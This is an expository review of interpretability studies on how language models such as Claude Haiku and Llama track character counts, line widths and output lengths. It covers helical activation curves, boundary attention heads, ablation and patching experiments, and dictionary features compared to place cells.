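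A model can also stop using information that its activations still contain. Dunefsky and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B for sentences of a given number of words ending in a given word. They then replaced the activations at the token "-word", as in "10-word", with those from a prompt asking for a shorter sentence. From about layer 4 to layer 18, this made the model much more likely to produce the final word early. After layer 18, it had almost no effect, so a probe that found the length at that token in layer 30 would be detecting information that no longer influenced where the sentence ended. These experiments replaced whole activations, so they show where the model keeps the length but not the shape of its representation.

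### Removing the count

To remove a subspace from an activation $x$, researchers subtract the part of $x$ that lies in it:

$$x \;\to\; x - Px ,$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the subspace. Gurnee and colleagues did this at one early layer of Haiku, using the top principal components of the mean activations for each count. They measured the effect on the model's loss, which is higher when it gives the true next token a lower probability. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a newline.

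They compared this with removing a random subspace of the same size, but that is a weak control. In a stream with 4,000 dimensions, a random six-dimensional subspace contains on average 0.15 percent of a vector's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. The contrast between newlines and other tokens is better evidence, because removing a subspace that the model needs for predicting words in general would have hurt its predictions of other tokens too.

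Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace found with PCA, or spanned by a set of features, may not be dedicated to the quantity used to find it, because other features could share it through superposition. They consider the experiment more justified for character count because the count is active at nearly every token. Superposition works best for features that are rarely active together, and a feature that is nearly always active would interfere with anything sharing its space. The small effect on other tokens also suggests that the subspace contains little else, but it doesn't rule out a feature that matters only for newlines, such as one indicating that the text is wrapped.

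Todd and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama. They measured line-breaking error, which is how far the first predicted newline falls from the correct width. Removing the top three principal components at layer 5 raised the error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a width of 150, and the increase was larger at greater widths. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace had no effect. Setting the three coordinates to their averages instead of zero gave very similar results, so the increase doesn't come merely from giving later layers an unusual vector. Line-breaking error doesn't measure whether predictions of ordinary words also worsened.

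### Moving the count

A more precise test is to change the count without removing it. Gurnee and colleagues took the aluminum passage, which is 42 characters into its line at "called", and replaced the activation $a$ with

$$a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c ,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean activation over all tokens with a count of $c$. This leaves alone whatever distinguishes "called" from an average token at the same position. They made the change at three adjacent early layers and also at the previous token, "also", because the attribution graph showed position features at both tokens. To keep the two consistent, they gave "also" a count six characters lower.

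If the model uses this count, substituting a value of 30 should make it behave as if 20 characters remained and write "aluminum" instead of a newline. Substituting the means did change the model's line-breaking, even when the substitution changed only the six-dimensional part of the activation, so that subspace contains a value the model acts on.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated both tests on the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining, which the boundary heads produce. As before, removing the subspace had a large effect only before newlines. By substituting means at the last token of the aluminum passage, they could raise or lower the probability of a newline. The tests cover both the comparison's input and its output, though both substitution experiments use a single passage. Inserting "@@" in that passage also disrupted the newline prediction, but this changed the text rather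 than a chosen subspace.

Substitution, which replaces the vector for one count with the vector for another, does not test the shape of the curve. It would work even if the 150 vectors were scattered through the six dimensions in no particular order, provided that later layers had learned which count each one represented. A test of shape has to compare points on the curve with points off it.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They fitted a smooth curve through the mean activations for each value, then moved the activation from one value to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the values in between, such as Tuesday on the way from Monday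 to Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between values that were not neighbors, and near the middle it sometimes went mostly to unrelated tokens.

The three-circle curve from the earlier worked example, which has a period of 160 characters, shows what the same test could reveal about character counts. The midpoint between the vectors for 20 and 100 has an inner product of 1/3 with each of those vectors, but −1/3 with the vector for 60. A model that compared counts by their position on this curve would treat the midpoint as a weak mixture of 20 and 100, and as evidence against 60. If the counts lay on a straight line, the midpoint would represent 60.

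Wurgaft and colleagues did not test character counts. They also ran their tests at layer 28 of a 32-layer model, where activations are already close to the model's final answer. The curve there may reflect which answers the model tends to confuse rather than a shape it used to compute them.

### Training a model toward an ideal helix

Todd and colleagues approached the question from the other direction. If the helix is what Llama uses to break lines, making it more regular should improve line-breaking. They defined an ideal helix in which a count of $i$ has the position

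$$u_i = \Big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi i}{155},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi i}{155},\ \tfrac{i}{155}\Big),$$

and rotated and scaled it to match the model's own mean activations. The period of 155 comes from the model's first two principal components. Three linear probes, trained to predict the cosine, the sine and the count, give the position of any activation relative to this helix. The researchers call the three directions the helix frame.

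They then trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of additional weights in an otherwise frozen model, in layers 0 to 5. Leaving out the weighting between its two terms, which was 1, the training minimized

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lVert \hat\mu_i - \mu_i\rVert^2}{r_0^2} + \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0} - \frac12\Big)^2 .$$

Here $\hat\mu_i$ is the mean position of tokens with a count of $i$, $\mu_i$ is its target on the ideal helix, and $r_0$ is the original spread of the means. The second term pushes $\sigma$, the scatter of tokens around the mean for their count, toward $\sigma_0/2$, half its original value. The objective does not include newlines or any other output of the model.

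The average line-breaking error, over widths up to 300, fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trained an adapter of the same size on the correct next tokens, reduced it to 4.6. With five or more earlier lines, the two trained models' errors differed by no more than about 0.4 characters. Todd and colleagues consider this a functional validation of the earlier accounts of how models count characters.

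It does show that a better internal count improves line-breaking. Whether the helix deserves the credit depends on what happens with other training targets, which the researchers also tried:

| Training target | Where the target applies | Error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 13.5 |
| Correct next tokens | Model output | 4.6 |
| Ideal helix | Helix frame | 7.3 |
| The count itself | Count probe | 7.9 |
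| Ideal circle | Cosine and sine probes | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced line | Count probe | 8.4 |
| Model's own curve, enlarged | Helix frame | 9.0 |
| Model's own curve, enlarged | Top three principal components | 9.6 |
| Ideal helix | Random three-dimensional subspace | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix | Top three principal components | 13.2 |

Training a single probe to read out the correct count, a target with no curve, gives about 90 percent of the helix's improvement. Even a helix in a random subspace gives nearly half. To place each count correctly in any subspace, the early layers have to compute the count more accurately, and the rest of the model may benefit wherever it reads the count. The helix still has a small advantage of 0.6 characters over the plain count, and results varied by only about 0.1 between training runs for each of these two targets.

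The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the ideal helix. Removing the top three principal components did so much damage, yet imposing an ideal helix there hardly helped. Enlarging the model's own curve in the same subspace reduced the error to 9.6, and a larger enlargement reduced it to 7.8. Later layers may depend on the curve's irregular shape.

Better line-breaking also does not require a more regular helix. The model with ordinary fine-tuning has the lowest error, but its helix is only slightly more regular than the original model's. The ideal helix accounts for 69 percent of the variance of individual tokens within the helix frame in the original model, 73 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, and 93 percent after training on the helix.

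### Why the improved helix does not transfer

If the regular helix caused the improvement, copying it into the original model should reproduce the improvement. Todd and colleagues replaced the original model's coordinates in the helix frame at layer 5 with those of the model trained on the helix. The error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Copying the same coordinates from the conventionally fine-tuned model also reduced it to 12.9.

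Replacing the whole activation at layer 5 necessarily gives an error of 7.3, because the adapter changes nothing after that layer. To see how widely the improvement is spread across directions, the researchers copied only those in which the two models' activations differed most. Copying 16 directions raised the error to 16.1, and copying 64 made almost no difference. The error fell to 9.3 only when they copied 1,024 of the 4,096 directions. But between layers 14 and 20, copying 64 directions was enough to reach about the same error.

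Removing the helix frame from the original model also had little effect on lines within the trained range of up to 150 characters, although it raised the error on wider lines. Removing the top three principal components had a large effect, even though both sets of directions supposedly encode the count. These results may be compatible, because the direction used to decode a quantity with a probe can differ from the direction in which activations vary with that quantity.

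Suppose that an activation has two coordinates,

$$x = (c+n,\ n),$$

where $c$ is the count and $n$ is unrelated noise with an average of zero. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the noise and gives exactly $c$. Its direction is $(1,-1)$. The mean activation for each count is $(c, 0)$, so PCA finds the direction $(1,0)$ instead. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(c/2+n,\ c/2+n)$, from which a later layer can still estimate the count. Removing the principal component leaves $(0, n)$, which contains no information about the count.

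The same is true in more dimensions. Removing the directions in which the means differ makes the means equal, so no linear readout can do better than guessing the average count. Removing probe directions doesn't guarantee this. The two results are therefore compatible. Llama needs the count to break lines, but within the trained range it doesn't need the three directions that the probes define. This could also explain why copying the helix frame had so little effect.

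The fitted period of about 155 characters may be a by-product of applying PCA to lines of up to 150 characters. When Todd and colleagues tested wider lines, with counts up to 300, the share of variance that the ideal helix explained in the original model fell from 69 to 18 percent. If Llama used a fixed cycle of 155 characters in those dimensions, the activations should have gone around a second time within the helix frame, but they did not. For counts up to 150, the ideal helix makes slightly less than one full turn, so its repeating form was never tested in training.

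These results have several possible explanations. Llama may use a curve that the helix frame captures poorly because the curve has a different shape or lies in other directions. The failure of the ideal helix in the top principal components fits this explanation. Alternatively, training on the helix may simply teach the early layers to count, with the shape of the target making little difference, which would explain why training on the plain count worked.

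Much of the improvement may also come from a better estimate of the line width rather than the count. The original model breaks too early at 33.9 percent of the points tested, and ordinary fine-tuning lowers this only to 29.9 percent. But if valid breaks count as no error, early breaks go from about 40 characters too soon on average to about 15. An error of 40 characters is much larger than one would expect from an imprecise count. It looks more like an error in the estimated width, and the largest improvements came on wide lines with few earlier lines to go by. If Llama, like Haiku, represents the width mostly in different directions from the count, a better estimate of the width would not transfer with the helix frame.

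A parallel experiment gives some support to this last explanation. Todd and colleagues trained Llama on questions such as "What month is four months after June?", using ideal circles for the two inputs, the month and the offset. Accuracy rose from 36.3 to 73.3 percent. Copying the improved circles into the original model raised its accuracy only to 37.3 percent, but copying 16 of the directions in which the models differed raised it to 68.9 percent. Those directions mostly represented the sum of the two inputs, which the training had not targeted. In line-breaking, the corresponding quantity would be the number of characters remaining. The researchers did not check whether the 64 directions that mattered in the later layers represent this number.

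### A circle of months that does not do the arithmetic

The months also show how a convincing curve can suggest the wrong computation. Engels and colleagues found the months arranged around a circle, where the natural way to add six months to August is to rotate by half a turn. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B does this, and found that it instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, then converts 14 to February.

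Their main evidence comes from copying activations between different kinds of prompt. They took the subspace that contains the result at layer 18 and copied its contents from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem. The model then tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all such prompts, more than 60 percent of its answers were the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and none were months. A rotation around a circle of twelve months would have represented 2 and 14 as the same point, so the copied activations would not have contained the number 14. In the opposite direction, copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to produce February.

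The circle of months is present at the input month's token throughout the model. At the final token, where the model computes the answer, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the output month until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the sum appeared. Changing the input month's position on its circle would change the answer whether the model rotates the circle or converts the month to a number, so this intervention cannot distinguish the two methods.

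The addition itself does use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. Feucht and colleagues traced it to 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, divided into groups that each handle one period. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent. They studied only one model and did not test subtraction or questions about the distance between two months.

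The evidence for twisting in Haiku is stronger than it was for rotating months, because the weights of the boundary heads line up each count with a slightly different width. Substituting counts does not test this step, since it would move the line break however the model compared count and width. A direct test would be to rotate the count within its subspace by a fixed amount and see whether line breaks shift by about the same number of characters at every width.

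## The same geometry in other models and for other quantities

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers cannot repeat Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on the same model. They have instead looked for the same geometry in models with public weights, and for quantities other than the character count. Four signs of this geometry in Haiku could also appear in other models: the mean activations for successive values form an ordered curve in a few dimensions, the similarities between them fall and rise again as the values get further apart, dictionary features tile the curve, and attention heads twist it to line up each value with a shifted value of another quantity.

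An ordered curve is the weakest evidence of the same geometry, because PCA produces one for almost any quantity whose neighboring values have similar vectors. The strongest evidence is an attention head that twists the curve, since this connects the curve's shape to a computation.

### Line-breaking in open-weight models

Sinii and Balagansky took 1,000 web documents without newlines and wrapped them at 150 characters. At each point where a line should end, they counted the prediction as correct if the model's most likely next token contained a newline. They also trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the character count.

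| Model | Newline accuracy | Best probe $R^2$ | Layer | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1% (all sizes) | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

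Even GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached only 19.7 percent, while Pythia-410m, with about a quarter as many, reached 63.8 percent. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that training data matters more than size, which is plausible given what the models were trained on. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, which includes source code, emails, chat logs and court opinions, the kinds of text that often have fixed-width lines.

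Within a family, accuracy does increase with size, at least among small models. It nearly doubled between Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, then rose only to 66.4 percent in the largest Pythia model tested. Qwen3 scored 39.0 percent at 0.6 billion parameters and at least 60.7 percent at 1.7 billion and above. But a twelvefold increase in GPT-2's size raised its accuracy by only about seven points. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in how they encode token position and how long they were trained, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. Doing so would require training the same architecture on two corpora, one of them without wrapped text.

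The probe results don't explain why some models place newlines more accurately than others. The probes read the count slightly better from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m, though the larger model places far more newlines correctly. The larger model may be better at estimating the line width, comparing it with the count, or predicting the next word. Gemma 3 4B has a low $R^2$ but belongs to a family that does the task well, so it could hold the count in a form that a linear probe reads badly.

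It is also unclear whether these models count characters at all. If counts are spread evenly up to 150, an $R^2$ of 0.868 means a typical error of about 16 characters, and Llama's 0.791 means about 20. A model that only counted tokens could do better. Tokens average about 4.5 characters, so there are about 17 in the first half of a 150-character line. If token lengths have a standard deviation of 2.5 characters (a reasonable guess), the total length of 17 tokens varies by about $2.5\sqrt{17} \approx 10$ characters. Counting tokens would then give an $R^2$ of about 0.94, higher than that of any model in the table. Haiku's 0.985 is too high to be explained by token counting alone.

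The newline accuracy is inconclusive because it is measured only where a break belongs. A model with a rough count could predict newlines at several word boundaries near the end of a line, and the premature ones would not lower its accuracy. A better test would compare lines that have the same number of tokens but different numbers of characters.

Another problem with wrapping everything at a width of 150 is that the number of characters remaining is always 150 minus the count, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. This might partly explain why the best layers come later than in Haiku, where a probe can already predict the count very accurately after layer 1. In Haiku, the boundary heads add information about the characters remaining only after the early layers have built the count. If the open models work similarly, a probe trained at a single width would benefit from both the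 count and this later information.

### Three components instead of six

Three components hold at least 93.9 percent of the variance of the mean activations in every model except GPT-2, and Todd and colleagues got a similar figure for Llama. In Haiku, reaching 95 percent takes six components. The open models may have simpler curves, but averaging can also make a curve look simpler than it is.

If a model's estimates scatter around the true count in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, averaging multiplies a wave with a period of $T$ characters by

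$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/T^2}.$$

A wave with a period of 50 characters keeps 82 percent of its height when the error is 5 characters, as in Haiku, but only 4 percent when the error is 20, which would make it almost invisible in the means. The probe's error in Llama probably overstates the scatter in the model's own estimate, but even an error of 12 would reduce the wave to about a third of its height.

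The curve is also more ordered in some models than in others. Sinii and Balagansky measured the share of steps from one count to the next that turned in the prevailing direction in the plane of the first two components. The share was 99.2 percent in Llama, 97.7 percent in Qwen3 8B, 80.0 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 57.7 percent in GPT-2. GPT-2's share is close to the 50 percent expected by chance, so GPT-2 hardly has an ordered curve for character count.

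The study found dictionary features that peak at different counts, but it did not examine attention heads. With public weights, anyone could repeat the comparison that revealed twisting in Haiku. The comparison requires probes for both line width and character count, so the text must be wrapped at many widths.

### Counting down to a target length

The closest match to Haiku's boundary heads comes from experiments in which Dunefsky and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to write sentences of a set number of words. The model nearly always gets the length exactly right up to 10 words, and at 24 words its median error is below four words.

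Since the length stored at the prompt's "-word" token has almost no effect after layer 18, the researchers looked for attention heads in that layer that copy information from it to later tokens. Only three copied a noticeable amount. Head 28 writes most strongly early in the sentence, head 24 around the middle, and head 30 just before the end. Their combined output rises smoothly toward the target length, whatever that length is.

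The same heads also work when the model has to infer the length from earlier strings, as in the experiment with substituted delimiters. The original strings had 30, 40 or 50 characters, and the substituted delimiters came from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The patched model matched the shorter length almost as accurately as when the prompt really contained short strings.

To see how the heads compare length and position, the researchers took each head's keys at a delimiter (the representation of the stored length, multiplied by $W_K$) and its queries in the next string (the representation of the current position, multiplied by $W_Q$). Both the keys and the queries lie on curves. In heads 24 and 30, the query for each position is most similar to the key for the same length. In head 28, it is most similar to the key for a somewhat longer length, so this head responds before the string is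 due to end. The similarities also show ringing, meaning that they rise and fall repeatedly away from the best match.

In this model, groups of eight heads share one key matrix, and the three countdown heads belong to the same group. They all read the same length curve, so any difference in offset between them has to come from their query matrices. This would be expected if the position curve has a shape that different matrices can shift by different amounts, although only head 28 clearly has an offset. The cosine similarities can't explain why heads 24 and 30 peak at different points in a sentence, because the researchers subtracted the average key and the average query before comparing them, and those averages also contribute to a head's real scores.

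The keys for different kinds of length also resemble one another. In prompts with random strings, DNA sequences or a requested number of words, the key for a length in one kind of prompt best matches the key for a proportional length in another. The correlations are strong ($r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97). This would happen if the model measured all these lengths in one unit, perhaps tokens. Haiku's line-breaking heads, by contrast, correct for the number of characters in each token.

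Dunefsky and colleagues then searched for other uses of the heads. They averaged the output of layer 18's attention at a fixed distance from the end of a sentence, subtracted the average at other distances, and looked for text that produced similar output. Among 10,000 samples from the Pile and 5,000 chat conversations, they found it near the ends of:

- DNA sequences that follow others of the same length
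- tweets embedded in news articles
- SHA-256 hashes, which always have 64 hexadecimal characters
- cells in ASCII tables, padded with spaces to a common width
- requested series of coin tosses

Haiku poems and rounded numbers also produced the same pattern. The researchers picked these cases by hand from the strongest matches. They intervened only on sentences and random strings, so the other cases show that the heads' output looks similar, not that it determines when a sequence ends.

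The agreement with Haiku is good evidence that two models from different developers compare lengths in a similar way, though the two studies are not fully independent because Gurnee and Ameisen worked on both.

### Remaining output length and the case for a straight line

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) studied a related quantity, the number of tokens a model has left to write in its answer. They trained linear probes on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each probe taking all layers as input at once. When Llama 3.1 8B was prompted to count down from a given number, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the length of the answer with an average error of 5 tokens, compared with 150 for always guessing the median. On school math problems, the probe's error was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for guessing the median. Some of that error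 is unavoidable, since the lengths of ten answers to the same problem typically differed from their median by about 35 tokens.

The estimate can also change partway through an answer. In Qwen3 4B, it rose by an average of 73 tokens at the word "Wait", where the model typically starts to reconsider, and fell by about one token at comparable positions. Merzouk and colleagues point out that the probe might be responding only to the word itself. They also added the probe's direction to Llama's activations at layer 24, which changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283, depending on the sign and strength. They did not try random directions for comparison, and none of their tests shows whether the model normally uses the estimate.

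They describe the encoding as linear, but an accurate linear probe cannot establish that. Since they did not examine the mean activations for each remaining length, their results are not evidence for or against a curve. Probes trained on one dataset often failed on another, and those trained on counting tasks almost always failed on natural language. These failures are slight evidence against a single straight direction shared by all tasks, though differences in the range of lengths could also cause them.

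A straight line would be a reasonable way to store such a rough estimate. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) gives a general reason why some tasks favor a line. Singh trained small transformers to identify which of two neighboring items comes first in a hidden order, then tested them on pairs further apart. The models learned to order the distant pairs, and with 15 items, position along the first principal component correlated with rank at 0.96.

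Singh's explanation assumes that the model decides by reading a score $s_i = w \cdot h_i$ from each item's embedding $h_i$ along a fixed direction $w$. Any part of the embedding perpendicular to $w$ makes the vector longer without changing the score. Training with weight decay penalizes length, so the best solution is

$$h_i = s_i\, w ,$$

a straight line with the items in order. Deciding which of two items is larger needs only a score that keeps rising. A boundary head needs a score that peaks when two quantities differ by a set amount, which a straight line cannot supply. On this account, ordered quantities have no single natural shape, and one should expect curves mainly where a model compares values by attention or has to tell many of them apart.

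Singh also looked at digits, months and words for size in the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The order of the digits had a correlation of about 0.81 with the second component. The order of the months had a correlation of only 0.41 with the component that matched it best, as expected because months form a cycle. These correlations are compatible with curves as well as lines.

### Brackets, indentation and numbers

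Bassi and Tomar looked for Haiku's geometry in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B, using the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, positions in tables, and the order of magnitude of numbers. They gave each attention head two scores. Let $\bar h_v$ be the mean activation for value $v$. The twist score compares the distances between these means before and after multiplication by the head's query matrix:

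$$\text{twist} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}\big(\lVert \bar h_u - \bar h_v\rVert,\ \lVert W_Q\bar h_u - W_Q\bar h_v\rVert\big),$$

with the correlation taken over all pairs of values $u$ and $v$. The ordinality score is the size of the rank correlation between the values and their positions along the first principal component of the multiplied means. It is 1 if the head keeps the values in perfect order along that component.

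The twist score involves only one curve, so a high score is not evidence of twisting in Haiku's sense. A head that filtered out a curve's slow waves and kept the fast ones would score high without comparing anything.

| Highest twist score of any head | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.131 |
| Indentation | 0.214 | 0.331 | 0.803 |
| Table row | 0.215 | 0.135 | 0.237 |
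| Order of magnitude | 0.210 | 0.288 | 0.724 |

Bassi and Tomar say the scores for indentation and magnitude are 4 to 10 times higher in Qwen than in Gemma, but their own figures give ratios of only 3.8 and 2.4 for indentation and 3.4 and 2.5 for magnitude. Part of the difference may arise because Qwen has 1,152 heads, against 208 and 672 in the Gemma models, and the maximum of a larger set tends to be higher. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because the ratio of the highest score to the average is similar in all three models, so Qwen's average must be higher too.

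The heads with the highest twist scores for indentation in Qwen have ordinality scores of at least 0.77, while those for magnitude score at most 0.23. The researchers conclude that the indentation heads rearrange the values coherently. But indentation has only six levels, and a random ordering of six values scores 0.77 or more about one time in ten. Several such heads are better evidence than one, though they all start from the same six means.

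The evidence for brackets is weaker than it first appears. In the middle and later layers, a single component holds more than 90 percent of the variance among the means for each depth, which Bassi and Tomar take as a one-dimensional manifold like Haiku's. But in the layer of Gemma 2 2B whose similarities they show, the means for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, and depth 0 stands apart. One outlier and a tight cluster always lie close to a line, whatever the order within the cluster. The probes were at least 99 percent accurate on the tokens used for training but only 53 to 57 percent accurate on new ones. That is well above the 9 percent expected from guessing evenly among 11 depths, but the drop suggests that the probes mostly memorized which tokens tend to occur at which depth.

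This also weakens the study's main generalization, that clean curves arise when a quantity can be computed from the token itself. One of its two examples is bracket depth, but the same bracket can occur at any depth, so finding the depth requires the earlier brackets. The other is the column number in a table, where the probes reached at least 98 percent accuracy and one component again accounts for most of the variance. A column separator looks the same in every column, so the model probably has to count there too.

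To test for tiling in each Gemma model, the researchers took the 20 dictionary features that varied most with a given quantity. They called a feature selective if its peak was more than three times its average, and monotonic if it only rose or only fell.

| Features out of 20, selective / monotonic | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 15 / 4 | 9 / 5 |
| Indentation | 7 / 4 | 8 / 4 |
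| Table row | 8 / 2 | 10 / 1 |
| Order of magnitude | 12 / 0 | 10 / 0 |

The counts of selective and monotonic features are both poor measures of tiling. Selective features tile a curve only if their peaks are spread along it, and those for indentation and table rows respond mostly to the value zero. Most features in a perfect tiling would rise and then fall, so the lack of monotonic features for magnitude is not a sign of failure. The better evidence against a curve for magnitude is that its means have no clear order and its features respond erratically.

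### Rows and columns in Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues found a much closer match within Haiku itself, for quantities unrelated to line length. In 20 synthetic markdown tables, which separate cells with vertical bars, one family of features responds to particular rows and another to particular columns. The researchers also trained probes for row and column numbers on larger tables. The similarities between these probes show ringing, and the probes' first three principal components trace the baseball-seam curve seen in the simulation of points on a sphere. However, training a classifier can alone produce some ringing, and the researchers did not report mean activations or examine attention heads for tables.

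The table scores the results on the four signs.

| Quantity and source | Ordered curve | Ringing | Tiling | Twisting head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character count in Haiku (Gurnee and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Table row and column in Haiku (Gurnee and colleagues) | Yes, in probes | Yes, in probes | Yes | Not tested |
| Character count in seven open models (Sinii and Balagansky) | Yes, except GPT-2 | Not reported | Yes, where tested | Not tested |
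| Target length in Llama 3.1 70B (Dunefsky and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | By heads; features not tested | One of three heads |
| Remaining output length (Merzouk and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Bracket depth (Bassi and Tomar) | No | No | Weak | Not tested |
| Indentation and table row (Bassi and Tomar) | Unclear | Not reported | Weak | Not tested |
| Order of magnitude (Bassi and Tomar) | No | Not reported | No | Not tested |

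## How dictionary features divide a curve between them

Tiling is the only one of the four signs of Haiku's geometry that depends on the dictionary as well as the model. The curve exists in the residual stream without a crosscoder, but training the crosscoder produces the features that cover it, so a different dictionary could divide the same curve differently.

### Ten features for 150 counts

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the count features in the attribution graph for the aluminum passage. Two features were active at "called", and one seemed to respond to counts of 35 to 55, the other to counts of 45 to 65. These ranges are approximate, since the count at "called" is 42, slightly below the second range. To find the other count features, the researchers averaged every feature's activation at each count and looked for averages that varied smoothly and widely with the count. Ten of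 the crosscoder's 10 million features met both conditions.

Each of the ten features has a hill-shaped tuning curve, and the curves overlap so that two features are active for most character counts. For two features to cover each of 150 counts, the ten features' ranges must add up to about 300 characters, or 30 each on average. The two features active at "called" each cover about 20 characters, and features at higher counts cover more.

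A hill-shaped tuning curve is evidence that the counts do not lie on a straight line. Along a straight line, a feature's activation, like an attention score, can only rise or only fall, so a peak near a count of 45 is possible only if the path bends. Unlike plots of principal components, this evidence doesn't depend on a choice of dimensions.

As with a single boundary head, one hill leaves the count ambiguous, and a neighboring feature settles it. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the decoder directions of two neighboring features, separated by an angle $\delta$. A point of length one that lies between them, at an angle $\varphi$ from $d_1$, is exactly

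$$x = \frac{\sin(\delta-\varphi)}{\sin\delta}\,d_1 + \frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin\delta}\,d_2 .$$

As the point moves from $d_1$ to $d_2$, the first activation falls from 1 to 0 and the second rises from 0 to 1, each along part of a sine wave. Gurnee and colleagues saw such sinusoidal profiles in Haiku's features, so they expected the reconstruction to follow a curve between neighboring directions.

To check how well the ten features capture the curve, the researchers rebuilt the residual stream at each token from those features alone, averaged the results for each count, and compared them with the true averages. The two curves nearly coincide, except that the rebuilt one has slight kinks near the feature directions. The researchers compare it to a spline, which approximates a smooth curve with short pieces joined end to end. According to the formula, each pair of neighboring features traces an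 arc in its own plane, and the kinks fall where the count passes a feature's peak, because a new pair then becomes active and the curve continues in a different plane. Sometimes a third feature is active too, which probably makes the kinks less sharp.

This comparison uses averages, so it shows that ten features can capture the curve through the means. It doesn't test how well they reproduce the model's estimate at a single token.

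### How far the comparison with place cells goes

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Gurnee and colleagues compare the count features to place cells on a one-dimensional track and to curve detectors in vision models, though they grant that the biological analogies are imperfect.

The ranges of Haiku's features widen in a different pattern from those of place cells. Tanni, de Cothi and Barry (2022), in *State transitions in the statistically stable place cell population*, recorded 629 place cells in five rats as they foraged in enclosures of up to 8.75 square meters. The regions where single cells fired were small and numerous near the walls, and larger but fewer in the middle. Haiku's features are narrow only at the start of a line and widen all the way along it, perhaps because the start is fixed while the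 position of the end varies from one document to the next.

Time cells, which are also neurons in the hippocampus, are a closer match. They fire one after another following a starting event, much as the count features activate in sequence after a newline. Cao, Bladon and colleagues (2022), in *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed*, analyzed 131 time cells in four rats during an eight-second delay. The duration of a cell's firing increased linearly with how late it fired. On the logarithmic scale they propose, width is proportional to the time since the start. By that rule, if a count feature that peaks at 45 has a width of 20, one that peaks at 135 would have a width of 60. Gurnee and colleagues describe the widening in Haiku as slow and give no formula, so the comparison can't be taken much further.

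Cao and colleagues also raise a problem that applies to Haiku. If a cell fires at a slightly different moment on each trial, its average response is wider than its response on any single trial. If that variation grows with time, averaging alone makes later cells look wider. Cao and colleagues statistically separated this effect from widening within trials, and found that the widening within trials was real. Haiku's tuning curves average over tokens with the same true count, and no one has separated the two effects there. If the model's estimate gets less precise further into the line, averaging may cause some of the widening.

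Each count feature has a single hill, but 84.8 percent of the place cells recorded by Tanni and colleagues had more than one firing region within or across the enclosures. Place cells can also change their preferred locations when the surroundings change. In *Place Cells in Head-Fixed Mice Navigating a Floating Real-World Environment*, only 3 percent of the 58 cells with firing regions on two different tracks kept the same location. Haiku's count features must mostly keep the same preferred counts from one passage to another, because averaging over many passages would otherwise flatten the hills.

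A more serious problem with the analogy is that place cells and count features are different kinds of units. A place cell is a physical part of the brain, so the way place cells tile a room shows how the brain encodes location. A count feature is a direction found by training a dictionary, so its narrow range could reflect how autoencoders describe curves in general. There are good reasons to expect autoencoders to describe curves this way.

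### Why training favors many directions

Many autoencoders are trained with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which charges for the sum of the activations. Consider a circle of radius one and a dictionary whose directions are evenly spaced around it. A point that lies exactly on one of the directions needs a total activation of 1. A point halfway between two directions needs more:

| Directions around the circle | Total activation needed at a halfway point |
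|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 1.08 |
| 24 | 1.01 |

Four feature directions are enough to reproduce a circle perfectly, but adding more lowers the sparsity penalty. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features on a circle. Each feature became active on its own arc, and the total loss fell slightly as the arcs got shorter.

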